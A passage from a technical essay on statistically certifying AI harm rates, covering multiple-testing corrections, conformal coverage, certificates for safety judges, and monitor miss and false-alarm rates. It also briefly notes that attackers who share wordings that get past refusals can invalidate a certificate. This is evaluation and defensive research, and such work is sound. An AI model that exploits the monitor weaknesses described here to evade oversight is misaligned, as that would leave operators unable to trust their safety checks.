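This holds even if the statements depend on each other. An operator can therefore use the same conversations to certify limits for twenty kinds of harm. Each statement then needs a $\delta$ of 0.25%, which takes about 6,000 clean conversations, twice as many as a single certificate requires.

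Choosing among candidates needs the same correction, even if the operator publishes only one certificate. Suppose an operator has 885 versions of the assistant, all with a true harm rate of 0.15%, and tests each on its own 3,000 conversations. About ten versions will pass, so the operator can almost always find one to release, and its certificate will be false. The figure of 885 comes from *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026), which compared that many policies for silencing alarms in intensive care. With a Bonferroni correction, each version has to pass at a $\delta$ of about 0.006%, which takes about 9,800 clean conversations, 3.3 times as many as one version would need on its own.

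A factor of 3.3 is small for 885 candidates, but it can be decisive when labeled data are scarce. When Syed and Yasaei used separate data to choose which candidates to test, successful certifications rose from 1 in 15 to 8 in 15.

### Corrections declared in advance

A correction for multiple tests works only if it covers every candidate that could have been selected. If an operator tests 885 versions, discards 884 and reports the remaining one as a single test, the certificate is invalid even though the formula is valid. The 3,000 clean conversations don't show that other versions were tested, so a reader has to rely on a record that the operator made beforehand.

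The operator can divide $\delta$ unequally, as long as the shares add up to at most $\delta$ and the operator fixes them before seeing the data, as with the probabilities $P(h)$ in a learning bound. If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the operator can give half of $\delta$ to the first version, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, and test each version on a fresh sample. The first version then needs about 3,700 clean conversations, and each later one needs about 690 more than the one before, so the tenth needs about 9,900.

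Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$. Suppose the assistant has a filter that refers risky cases to a clinician, and the operator wants the least restrictive threshold that meets the limit. The operator lists the thresholds in advance, from most to least cautious, and tests each in turn at the full 5%. Testing stops at the first threshold that fails, and the operator may use any threshold that passed.

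A threshold is unsafe if its true risk is above the limit. Testing stops at the first failure, so the operator can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes. That happens with probability at most 5%, so the chance of any false approval is at most 5%, however long the list is.

Farzaneh and Simeone stress that the order must not come from the calibration data. An operator who sorts the thresholds by their results on those data and then tests them in that order has already used the data to choose. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes how to learn a good order from data by using one part of the sample to find it and the other part for the tests.

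A poor testing order can make the method useless. In the alarm study, the smallest threshold silenced no alarms, so there was no evidence about its error rate. Testing from the smallest threshold upwards would have stopped at the first step in 15 of 18 runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow $\delta$ to be divided among several starting points along the list, which gives some protection against a bad one.

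Extending the sample after seeing failures can also raise the chance of error above $\delta$ without the operator noticing. Suppose the operator plans for 3,000 conversations, finds a harmful one, and continues to 4,740, the size at which one failure still gives an upper limit of 0.1%. After a second failure the operator continues to about 6,300, and after a third to 7,750. Each calculation would be correct if the operator had planned that size from the start. But with these extensions, an assistant whose true rate of harmful conversations is just above 0.1% has about an 11% chance of passing at some point, instead of 5%.

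Farzaneh and Simeone describe a tool called an e-value that allows this kind of flexibility. It is a non-negative score whose average is at most 1 when the model exceeds the limit, so a high score is evidence that the model meets the limit. The score can be the balance of a betting account that starts at 1. For a limit of 0.1%, the operator might multiply the balance by about 1.0008 after each harmless conversation and by 0.2 after each harmful one. If the true rate of harmful conversations is 0.1% or more, the balance doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

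The operator can check this account after every conversation and stop whenever it reaches 20. Reaching 20 takes about 3,740 conversations if all are harmless and about 5,750 if one is harmful, compared with 3,000 and 4,740 for tests of a fixed size. The operator can choose when to stop, but has to fix the rule for placing bets before seeing the conversations that settle them.

### Guarantees for most samples and guarantees on average

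In a held-out certificate, $\delta$ bounds the probability of drawing a sample for which the certified bound is false. The usual conformal guarantee averages over calibration samples as well as new cases, so it does not establish how well a system works after one particular calibration.

Suppose a hospital uses a model that reports a set of possible diagnoses, and wants the set to include the right one for 90% of patients. Split conformal prediction, the usual version of the method, scores $n$ calibration cases by how poorly the model did on the right diagnosis and sets a threshold at the $k$th smallest score, where $k$ is $0.9(n+1)$ rounded up. The model's coverage is the share of all patients whose score is at or below this threshold.

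The coverage depends on which cases the hospital happened to draw. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, its distribution is known exactly. Replace each calibration score with the share of all patients who score below it. These shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the $k$th smallest of them, so it follows a beta distribution:

$$C\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k).$$

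The distribution doesn't depend on the model or the disease. The table gives the results for a 90% target.

| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Calibrations with coverage below 85% | Coverage that 95% of calibrations reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% | 74% |
| 30 | 90.3% | 5.2 points | 15% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | almost none | 88% |

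Average coverage is at least 90% in every row, as the usual guarantee requires. But a hospital that calibrates once gets a single draw from the distribution of coverage, as Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, and with that many, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

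Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested the method on images of colon tissue. With 10 calibration images, 19% of calibrations had coverage below 85%, close to the 20% in the table. They argue that the usual guarantee effectively assumes frequent recalibration on fresh data, which they consider impractical in clinical practice. They worry that clinicians told that the guarantee holds for any sample size will conclude that a very small sample is enough.

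Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, had already proved a guarantee in PAC form for split conformal prediction. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration samples, the error rate for new cases is at most

$$\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user aims for, 10% in the example. With 1,000 cases and a $\delta$ of 5%, the extra term is 3.9 percentage points. Vovk also gives an exact binomial version, which is much tighter. It shows that the hospital can be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage if it aims for about 91.5%.

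Kladny and colleagues object that such guarantees become useful only with very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for a hospital with 1,000 labeled cases, which has to raise its target by only 1.5 points. The objection is fair for a hospital with 10 cases, which can be 95% confident only that coverage is at least 74%, even if it sets its threshold at the highest of its ten scores.

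Vovk notes that his bound closely resembles the one Langford gives for held-out tests. The main difference is that Langford's formula uses the number of errors the tester observed, while Vovk's uses approximately the number the user's target implies. The medical assistant's certificate therefore already has the stronger form, and an operator who replaces it with a conformal guarantee should check whether the new guarantee has that form too.

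The two kinds of guarantee are related but not interchangeable. According to *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), a guarantee of coverage $1-\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$ implies average coverage of at least $(1-\delta)(1-\alpha)$. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, that is 85.5%. An average error rate of 10% would by itself allow almost half of all calibrations to have error rates of 20% or more. The beta distribution rules this out for split conformal prediction with 1,000 cases, but other methods need their own proofs. Full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for both fitting and calibration, has the same kind of average guarantee, but *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that it cannot provide the high-confidence guarantee without further assumptions.

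The stronger guarantee removes the average over calibration samples, but Lee and Ren (2025) observe in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* that such results still average over the cases the system will meet. A hospital can have a lucky calibration sample and 92% coverage overall while its model misses the right diagnosis for nearly everyone with a rare disease.

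## The distribution that the probability is taken over

Suppose the medical assistant's operator publishes two certificates, each stating with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of replies are harmful. For the first, she drew 3,000 conversations at random from the assistant's traffic. For the second, she asked the assistant the same question about ibuprofen 3,000 times. Neither sample contained a harmful reply, so the same formula gives the same bound for both. But the second certificate covers only replies to the ibuprofen question, and it would still be true if the assistant gave dangerous advice about every other drug.

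The traffic certificate doesn't imply the ibuprofen one either. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the assistant replies harmfully to prompt $x$. The ibuprofen test bounds $p(x)$ for one prompt, while the traffic test bounds the average, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[p(x)]$, which can be low even if $p(x)$ is 1 for a rare prompt.

### Drawn or held fixed

At least four parts of a test can vary. A bound averages over the parts the tester drew at random and applies only to the values of the parts she held fixed.

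| Part of the test | If the tester draws it | If the tester holds it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Average over a population of prompts | This prompt or this list only |
| The model's choice of words | Average over the replies the model might give | One reply per prompt |
| The user's later turns | Average over the reactions of the users sampled | This script only |
| The verdict | Average over possible reviewers | Failure as this reviewer or judge defines it |

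**The model's choice of words.** A language model usually picks each word at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the most likely words. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely word, so asking about ibuprofen 3,000 times would produce the same reply 3,000 times, which counts as one draw. How the words are picked can change a comparison between models. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely answer to each harmful request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers equally often. After 10,000 random answers per request, Qwen had given at least one harmful answer to 64% of the requests, ten percentage points fewer than Llama.

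**The user's later turns.** In a longer conversation, what the user writes next depends on what the model has just replied. If $c_t$ is the user's turn and $y_t$ the model's reply, the probability of a whole conversation is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr\nolimits_{\text{user}}(c_t\mid\text{earlier turns})\;\Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(y_t\mid\text{earlier turns},\,c_t).$$

Conversations sampled from real traffic include real users' reactions, but a tester without traffic has to simulate them. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, do this with a graph that connects similar queries. In one version, the simulated user picks queries from the graph at random. In another, each query resembles the one before. In a third, the user moves towards a harmful goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal. A judge model decides whether any reply reached the goal, and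 the counts give a confidence interval for the probability that a simulated conversation reaches it.

A distribution over conversations covers far more than a fixed script. Twenty scripted conversations of five turns can reveal at most twenty failures, but their 100 queries can be recombined into ten billion five-turn sequences. For the worst model, the certified lower limit on the probability of a catastrophic reply was as high as 70%, where that probability is the share of the simulated user's conversations that would contain such a reply. Wang and colleagues chose their distributions to imitate plausible attackers, and the confidence level does not account for real attackers behaving differently.

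The product also shows why an operator can't certify a new version of an assistant by replaying old users' messages. Those users were responding to the old version's replies. If the new version asks about allergies first, the user's next logged message doesn't answer that question.

The same assistant can have different failure rates depending on how the operator reaches a verdict on each reply. Suppose two of five reviewers would call a certain reply harmful. Under a majority vote, it counts as harmless. If the operator instead sends each reply to one reviewer chosen at random, that reply has a 40% chance of counting as a failure. Both are legitimate ways to define the failure rate.

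### One prompt, many replies

Nazeri and colleagues study the same type of test as the ibuprofen one, but with more dangerous prompts. They fix the prompt, the temperature and the number of most likely words the model may choose from (top-K), then bound the probability that the reply is harmful. In one experiment, they asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. They limited each run to about 1,000 generated tokens, enough for fewer than a hundred short replies, and ordinary sampling produced no harmful replies. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of a harmful reply was 3.8% at a temperature of 0.2 and 5.2% at a temperature of 1.

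The paper's main contribution is a lower limit on the probability of harm. The model assigns a probability to every word, so multiplying the probabilities of the words in a reply gives the exact probability of that reply. The algorithm searches for harmful replies and adds up their probabilities, and the total can't exceed the true probability of harm. This limit needs no $\delta$ because it doesn't depend on drawing a representative sample. With a top-K of 10, the limit was about $4\times10^{-19}$ at a temperature of 0.2 and $4\times10^{-7}$ at a temperature of 1.

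A lower limit can disprove the claim that a model never gives a certain kind of reply, but it can't show that the model is safe. At a temperature of 1, the upper and lower limits still differ by a factor of 100,000. Each pair of limits also applies to only one setting. In another example, with the same prompt and model, sampling found no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1.

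A bound for one prompt doesn't extend even to a paraphrase of it, because a small change in wording can shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

### From a list of questions to a population

Testers more often use a list of prompts. Suppose the operator takes 300 medical questions, collects ten random answers to each, and finds all 3,000 answers harmless. She can be 95% confident that the average harm rate on these 300 questions is at most 0.1%. If she drew the questions at random from the assistant's traffic, she can also be 95% confident that the average harm rate across that traffic is at most 1%. This limit is higher because she has only 300 random draws from the traffic, and repeating those questions would not reveal a question outside the list that always gets a harmful answer.

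Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, give names to these two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test. A simple average over the test can estimate either, but the uncertainty differs. With $m$ questions and $k$ answers to each, the variance of the average is

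$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}}_{\text{benchmark accuracy}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}}_{\text{generalized accuracy}},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much the model's answers to the same question vary, and $\sigma_b^2$ how much its success rate varies between questions. Extra answers to the same questions reduce only the terms with $k$ in them.

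The balance between the two variances depends on the task. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the publication, compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On judging whether arguments are logically valid, they answered each question less consistently, and their performance varied less from question to question. Collecting repeated answers therefore helps more on the logic task, while adding new questions helps more on the table task.

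The researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can be demonstrably better on these particular questions without being demonstrably better on questions of this kind. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs to know which accuracy an interval describes.

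Neither accuracy measures how the model performs on deployment traffic. Generalized accuracy refers to questions like those in the benchmark, and the benchmark's writers determined what those are like. Suppose the operator's staff write 3,000 medical questions, and the assistant answers each harmlessly at temperature zero. Nothing in this test was random, so the zero-failure formula does not apply, and the result covers only those 3,000 questions.

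If 2% of users ask about giving adult medicines to children, a random sample of 3,000 conversations is almost certain to include some of those questions, but a hand-built set will include none, however large it is, if nobody on the staff thought of the topic.

The harm rate in traffic could be lower than in the test because the operator's questions are harder than real ones, but she needs separate evidence for this, and test writers may be poor judges of difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that the question writers assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for the models.

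Splitting a hand-built set at random doesn't solve the problem either. Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst harm probabilities among the other 70%, which they called the deployment set, and the predictions were accurate. But the requests were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, so almost every original had rewordings on both sides of the split. The experiment therefore supports predictions about new wordings of the same requests, but provides no evidence about requests outside the set.

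### Certificates for safety judges

The certificates from Lamb and colleagues involve two models. A generator $G$ answers prompts, and a judge $h$ labels each prompt and reply as safe or unsafe. The reference distribution is therefore a joint one: a prompt $x$ comes from a distribution $P$, and the generator then draws a reply $y$ to it. The judge's risk is

$$R_G(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim G(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\ell\big(h(x,y),z^*(x,y)\big)\right],$$

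where $z^*(x,y)$ is the correct label, which they assume exists for every pair. The risk is the rate at which the judge mislabels replies. A certified error of 17% doesn't mean that 17% of the generator's replies are harmful.

**The bound.** The researchers start with an existing guardrail model, leave its weights alone and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for the new labeling task. They then round the adapter's numbers and compress them into a file. If the file has $|h|$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

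$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(h)\,\|\,R_G(h)\big)\ \le\ \frac{(|h|+c)\ln 2+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{n}.$$

Here $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ measures how far apart two error rates are, and $c$ is the number of bits needed to record the file's length, which is 11 for an 80-bit file. The certified error is the largest $R_G(h)$ that satisfies the inequality. For an 80-bit adapter that mislabels 16% of the sample, the certified error is 34.8% if the sample has 792 cases and 16.8% if it has 300,567.

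The file has to include everything the training data influenced. In the most compressed design, the adapter for an eight-billion-parameter judge has one trained number for each of the judge's 32 layers. At two bits each, these numbers take 64 bits, and a single 16-bit scale shared by all layers brings the total to 80. A separate scale for each layer would bring it to 576. The random seed and the choice among configurations add a few more bits to either total.

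The researchers tested five judges on four public datasets. The largest, from *BeaverTails* (2023), contains questions and answers that crowdworkers labeled for harm. The table gives the range across the five judges for the most compressed adapters, at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Source of the replies | Cases | Certified error | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | Ten open-weight models | 792 | 36–40% | 14–20% |
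| OpenAI Moderation | None (prompts only) | 1,344 | 26–31% | 13–20% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mistral-7B | 28,984 | 18–32% | 14–28% |
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | 300,567 | 17–23% | 16–21% |

Standard LoRA adapters had test errors 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower on BeaverTails, but their certified errors were all 100%. LoRA-XS, an intermediate design, had certified errors of 21% to 24% on BeaverTails and at least 96% on Egida. An operator who requires this kind of certificate may therefore have to deploy a slightly less accurate judge. The certificates are tightest on the large datasets, where the certified error is often within a few percentage points of the test error.

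The 17% to 23% range applies to judging replies from Alpaca-7B, a small model released in 2023, to the prompts in BeaverTails. It doesn't carry over to replies from another model, even a safer one. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies and misses 5% of harmful ones. If half the replies are harmful, its error is 17.5%. If the operator switches to a model whose replies are almost never harmful, the same judge's error rises to about 30%.

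The Egida certificate covers a mixture of ten models and doesn't transfer to any one of them. If each model supplied a tenth of the replies, the judge could have an overall error of 20% while mislabeling every reply from one model and 11% of the rest. The researchers also removed prompts longer than 5,000 characters and replies longer than 10,000 from Egida and Aegis, so neither certificate covers an attack that depends on a very long prompt.

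The Egida cases come from a random split of 1,000 examples, which left 792 for certification and 196 for testing after the removals. Since the researchers had already seen four fifths of this pool, the certificate is useful only as a statement about the wider population of jailbreak attempts that the pool represents. That reading assumes the pool is in effect a random sample from that population.

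The number of independent draws in BeaverTails is also uncertain. The full dataset has 333,963 labeled entries, but only 16,851 different prompts and 99,734 different question–answer pairs, because several crowdworkers labeled each pair. Entries that share a prompt aren't independent draws from the joint distribution. If each prompt counts as one draw, the 16.8% in the example above becomes about 20%. The bound is still useful, but the extra margin is several times larger than it would be with 300,567 independent cases.

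### Changes that end a certificate

The conditions that Lamb and colleagues set for the generator (the same weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and mix of prompts) also apply to the medical assistant's own certificate. Few products meet them for long. Any of these ordinary events would end the certificate:

- The developer fine-tunes the model again, or a supplier replaces it under the same name.
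- The operator cuts costs by serving a compressed copy or sending easy questions to a smaller model.
- An engineer changes the temperature or the maximum length of a reply.
- Someone adds a sentence to the system prompt, or connects the assistant to a search tool whose results become part of its input.
- The company launches the assistant in another country, or lets users upload test results.
- A new filter blocks some prompts before they reach the assistant, which changes the mix of those that remain.
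- Flu season starts, or users begin sharing a wording that gets past the assistant's refusals.

A certificate for a judge also ends if someone changes the judge's instructions or the score at which it flags a reply.

Under these conditions, a generator may be a mixture of models, as in Egida, provided the mixture stays the same. The prompts may include attacks, provided that attacks are as common and of the same kinds after certification as in the sample. Attackers who notice which prompts work and send more of them break this condition, even if the company doesn't change the product.

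When a certificate ends, its bound no longer limits the harm rate, though the rate may not have risen. If $\varepsilon$ is small, even a small change in traffic can push the harm rate far above it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and 1% of next month's conversations are of a new kind, while the rest are unchanged. The certificate then allows a harm rate of up to about 1.1%, eleven times the original limit.

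If the operator draws her 3,000 conversations at random from all of March's logs, the bound holds for March, even if the mix of questions shifted during the month. Applying the bound to future traffic, such as April's, assumes that those conversations come from the same distribution, even if she knows of no change. The March sample can't test that assumption, and $\delta$ doesn't include the chance that it is wrong.

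## Average loss and the probability of a named behavior

Even if the traffic never changes, a certificate covers only the loss that the tester averaged. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the user of these methods chooses that loss. The medical assistant's certificate uses a loss of 1 or 0, so its 0.1% is the probability that a conversation is harmful. Suppose a reviewer instead grades each conversation from 0 (no danger) to 1 (extreme danger), and the operator certifies that the average grade is at most 0.02. More than 2% of conversations could still be dangerous.

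### From an average to a probability

Markov's inequality gives the most that follows from the average alone. For any loss that is never negative and any level $t>0$,

$$\Pr(\ell\ge t)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{t}.$$

Conversations with a grade of at least $t$ add at least $t$ times their share to the average, so their share can't exceed the average divided by $t$. If the average is at most 0.02, at most 4% of conversations can have a grade of 0.5 or more, and at most 2% can have a grade of 1. For grades of 0.02 or more, the limit is 100%, which is no restriction.

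The 4% is correct for the worst case, in which 4% of conversations get exactly 0.5 and the rest get 0. The operator can often get a tighter bound from the same grades. If none of her 3,000 conversations got 0.5 or more, she can define a new loss that is 1 for grades of 0.5 or more and 0 otherwise. The zero-failure formula then limits the share of conversations with such grades to 0.1%, one-fortieth of the limit from Markov's inequality. Mohandas proposes this kind of loss for severe failures. The operator has to fix the cut-off before she sees the grades, or correct for having chosen it afterwards.

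Farzaneh and Simeone certified settings for a wireless network that kept the average packet delay below 10 milliseconds, but more than a tenth of packets took longer than that. They then certified that at least 90% of packets would arrive within 10 milliseconds. This second guarantee is equivalent to keeping the average loss at or below 0.1, where the loss is 1 for a late packet and 0 for any other.

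Markov's inequality limits how often a named behavior occurs only if every instance of it gets at least a known grade above zero. For example, if the reviewer always gives replies that recommend an overdose at least 0.1, an average grade of 0.02 means that such replies occur in up to 20% of conversations. If some of these replies get 0 because the rest of the advice is careful, the average grade implies no limit. Log loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text, doesn't single out a behavior either.

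A similar problem arises when a model acts through software tools. A request to send an email has several fields, including the recipient and the body. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) warns that if a tester certifies the request as a whole, averaging over the many harmless fields can hide a failure in a rare but dangerous one. If a request has ten fields and the loss is the share that are wrong, an attacker who changes only the recipient causes a loss of 0.1. The paper proposes giving each type of field its own limit and threshold.

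To certify the probability of a behavior, the tester therefore needs an indicator loss, which is 1 exactly when the behavior occurs. If the loss is also 1 for some other replies, the bound still holds but may be higher than necessary. If the loss is 0 for some overdoses, the true overdose rate may exceed the bound.

### Misses and false alarms

An indicator loss can still combine two errors with very different consequences. The assistant's filter, which refers users to a clinician when a draft reply looks dangerous, can miss a dangerous draft or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. If a share $\pi$ of drafts is dangerous, $m$ is the share of dangerous drafts that the filter misses, and $f$ is the share of harmless drafts that it flags, the overall error rate is

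$$\text{error}=\pi m+(1-\pi)f.$$

When $\pi$ is small, $m$ has little effect on the total. The table compares three filters on 10,000 drafts, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Filter | Dangerous drafts missed | Harmless drafts flagged | Overall error | Miss rate | Dangerous share of drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Cautious about flagging | 60 | 20 | 0.8% | 60% | 0.6% |
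| Quick to flag | 5 | 295 | 3.0% | 5% | 0.05% |

The filter with the lowest overall error misses 60 of the 100 dangerous drafts, while the one with the highest error misses only five. An operator can conclude from a certified error of $\varepsilon$ only that the miss rate is at most $\varepsilon/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of replies that are harmful. The lowest error that Lamb and colleagues certified for a guardrail was about 17%. A guardrail with that error could miss up to about 34% of the harmful replies if half of all replies are harmful, and all of them if a tenth are.

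*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately for monitors that check an agent's actions before they take effect. To certify a miss rate, the tester needs dangerous cases, and random sampling supplies few of them. Among 3,000 random drafts, about 30 would be dangerous. Even if the filter caught all 30, its miss rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. Certifying a miss rate of 1% requires about 300 dangerous drafts without a miss, which means sampling about 30,000 drafts at random.

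The operator could collect dangerous drafts in another way, such as by asking staff to provoke them. Ray's guarantee then requires these drafts to be statistically interchangeable with the dangerous drafts that will reach the filter in use. A limit on misses also needs to be paired with a false-alarm rate, because a filter can meet any such limit by blocking everything.

### How Learn-then-Test certifies a chosen property

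Suppose the operator has 400 dangerous drafts and wants a filter that misses at most 5% of such drafts, with as few false alarms as possible. Learn-then-Test, the method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced for choosing settings, takes four steps.

1. **Candidates.** She lists ten thresholds for the filter's danger score before looking at the 400 drafts.
2. **A test for each.** For each threshold, she counts the misses and computes a p-value. This is the probability of so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly 5%. Twelve misses give a p-value of 3.6%, nine give 0.42% and six give 0.02%.
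3. **A correction.** With ten candidates, she divides her $\delta$ of 5% by ten and keeps only thresholds with p-values of at most 0.5%. A threshold therefore passes with up to nine misses. If it had been the only candidate, it could have passed with twelve.
4. **A selection.** From the thresholds that passed, she picks the one with the fewest false alarms. If none passed, she has no certified filter.

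She can reuse the same data for the last step. With probability at least 95%, every threshold that passed meets the limit, so the one she picks does too, however she picks it. The certificate covers only misses. She has an estimate of the false-alarm rate, but would need another test to certify it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' method works for any property that has a valid p-value. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, it doesn't require the risk to rise or fall steadily as the threshold changes. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) applies it to a service that cuts a model's reasoning short to save computation. The candidates run from long reasoning budgets to short ones, and the risk is an average over both the questions and the randomness in the model's answers.

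### Silencing alarms in intensive care

Syed and Yasaei used Learn-then-Test on alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a potentially life-threatening heart rhythm. Their data came from a public collection of 5,037 alarms from three US hospitals. Experts had judged 71% of these alarms false. Constant false alarms make staff less attentive, but silencing a real one can delay treatment.

A neural network uses the heart and pulse signals to estimate the probability that an alarm is genuine, and it scores how reliable the signals are. A policy suppresses an alarm if the probability is low enough and the reliability high enough, keeps alarms that are probably genuine, and defers the rest for review. The researchers combined 59 probability thresholds with 15 reliability thresholds to get 885 candidate policies.

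The certified property was the share of suppressed alarms that were genuine. For each candidate policy, the researchers calculated a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on this share, using a $\delta$ of 5% divided by 885. They kept the policies whose upper limit was within a budget, such as 5%, and selected the one that suppressed the most false alarms. With this correction, a policy that suppresses no genuine alarms in the sample must suppress at least 191 false ones to meet a 5% budget, compared with 59 if it were the only candidate tested.

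The researchers divided the data in five ways and trained the network with three random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. With a 10% budget, every run certified a policy. Together, these policies suppressed 10,138 alarms in the evaluation data, of which 690 (6.8%) were genuine, well within the budget. But the evaluation data contained only 4,323 genuine alarms, counting each of the 1,441 in the collection once per seed, so the policies suppressed 16% of the genuine alarms.

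With a 5% budget, the policies silenced 105 genuine alarms, or 2.4% of the total. Four of the 15 runs certified no policy and so silenced nothing, which lowers this rate. If each run had the same number of genuine alarms, the rate across the other 11 would be about 3.3%.

The certified share and the share that matters to a patient with a genuine alarm are related by

$$\Pr(\text{suppressed}\mid\text{genuine})=\Pr(\text{genuine}\mid\text{suppressed})\times\frac{\Pr(\text{suppressed})}{\Pr(\text{genuine})}.$$

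Under the 10% budget, the policies suppressed 67% of all alarms, and about 29% of all alarms were genuine. The budget would therefore have allowed them to suppress about 23% of genuine alarms. The gap between the budget and the share of genuine alarms it allows a policy to suppress widens as genuine alarms become rarer. If only 2% of alarms were genuine, a policy that suppressed every alarm would meet a 5% budget.

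Syed and Yasaei state this distinction. They write that a clinician would ask what share of genuine alarms was suppressed, and they want readers to judge their claims by the 5% budget. On the benchmark's official test set of 482 alarms, policies certified at 5% did much better than in the development data, suppressing about 75% of the false alarms and one to three of the 137 genuine ones, depending on the seed.

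The reliability score did not help, and removing it cut the number of candidates from 885 to 59. With fewer candidates, 14 of the 15 runs certified a policy at the 5% budget, up from 11, and the average share of false alarms suppressed rose from 38% to 57%.

Searching many candidates hurt performance more in a stricter version of the experiment, which used about half of the calibration data to select a policy and the other half to certify it. With 885 candidates, only one of 15 runs succeeded, and the average share of false alarms suppressed was 3.9%. With 30 candidates, seven runs succeeded and the share was 21.4%. With three candidates, only one run succeeded, so a very short list can also fail. Syed and Yasaei had 1,555 labeled alarms and estimate that certifying the 5% budget in every run would take about 4,000 with 885 candidates and 2,000 with 59.

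These drawbacks might lead a developer to skip the correction. The study compared four ways of selecting from the 59 policies at the 5% budget. The table shows the three that are meant to limit the share of suppressed alarms that were genuine.

| Rule for accepting a policy | Runs that accepted one | Of these, within budget on evaluation data | False alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share at most 5% | 15 | 5 | 83% |
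| Upper limit at most 5%, no correction | 14 | 11 | 72% |
| Upper limit at most 5%, corrected for 59 candidates | 14 | 14 | 57% |

The simplest rule suppressed the most false alarms, but two thirds of its policies exceeded the budget on the evaluation data. None of the corrected rule's policies did, although the 15 runs reuse the same alarms and so are not independent trials. Split conformal prediction, which is not in the table, accepted a policy in every run and suppressed 68% of the false alarms. However, it limits a different quantity, the share of genuine alarms that are suppressed.

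The certificates also assume that alarms are independent draws, but the 5,037 alarms came from only 2,260 recordings. No certification decision changed when the researchers resampled whole recordings, which they treat as a sensitivity check rather than a second certificate. The budget limits only the average over all suppressed alarms, and in some runs the average for those without a usable pulse signal exceeded it.

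### Several properties at once

Certifying one property does not guarantee another. Farzaneh and Simeone certified settings for a wireless network with two classes of traffic, each with its own limit on average delay. Settings certified only for the first limit exceeded the second in 83% of 100 runs, and settings certified only for the second exceeded the first in 87%.

Suppose the medical assistant's operator wants to publish two limits, 0.1% for dangerous advice and 0.5% for leaks of personal data, with 95% confidence that both are true. She can split her $\delta$ of 5% between them, for example 4% for advice and 1% for leaks. The advice limit then requires about 3,200 clean conversations and the leak limit about 920. She can use the same conversations for both, as with any Bonferroni correction.

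The operator can avoid splitting $\delta$ if she approves the assistant only when it passes both tests. An assistant that exceeds the leak limit passes the leak test at most 5% of the time, so it is approved at most 5% of the time. The same is true of the advice limit, so each test can use the full 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues express this rule by taking the largest of the p-values. If the operator wants to publish whichever limits pass, she still has to split $\delta$.

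Mohandas describes another option, a single loss that is 1 if a reply breaks any of several rules. If 3,000 conversations break none of them, the probability of breaking at least one rule is at most 0.1%, and so is the probability of breaking any particular rule. But a minor leak then counts as much as dangerous advice, and one such leak raises the upper limit on all of these probabilities to 0.16%.

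### Steps and whole tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, so the tester also has to choose between a loss per step and a loss per task. Even if every task takes 50 steps and 0.1% of steps fail on average, the share of tasks with at least one failed step depends on how the failures are spread across tasks.

| How the failed steps are distributed | Tasks with at least one failure |
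|---|---|
| A few tasks fail at every step and the others at none | 0.1% |
| Steps fail independently | 4.9% |
| No task has more than one failed step | 5% |

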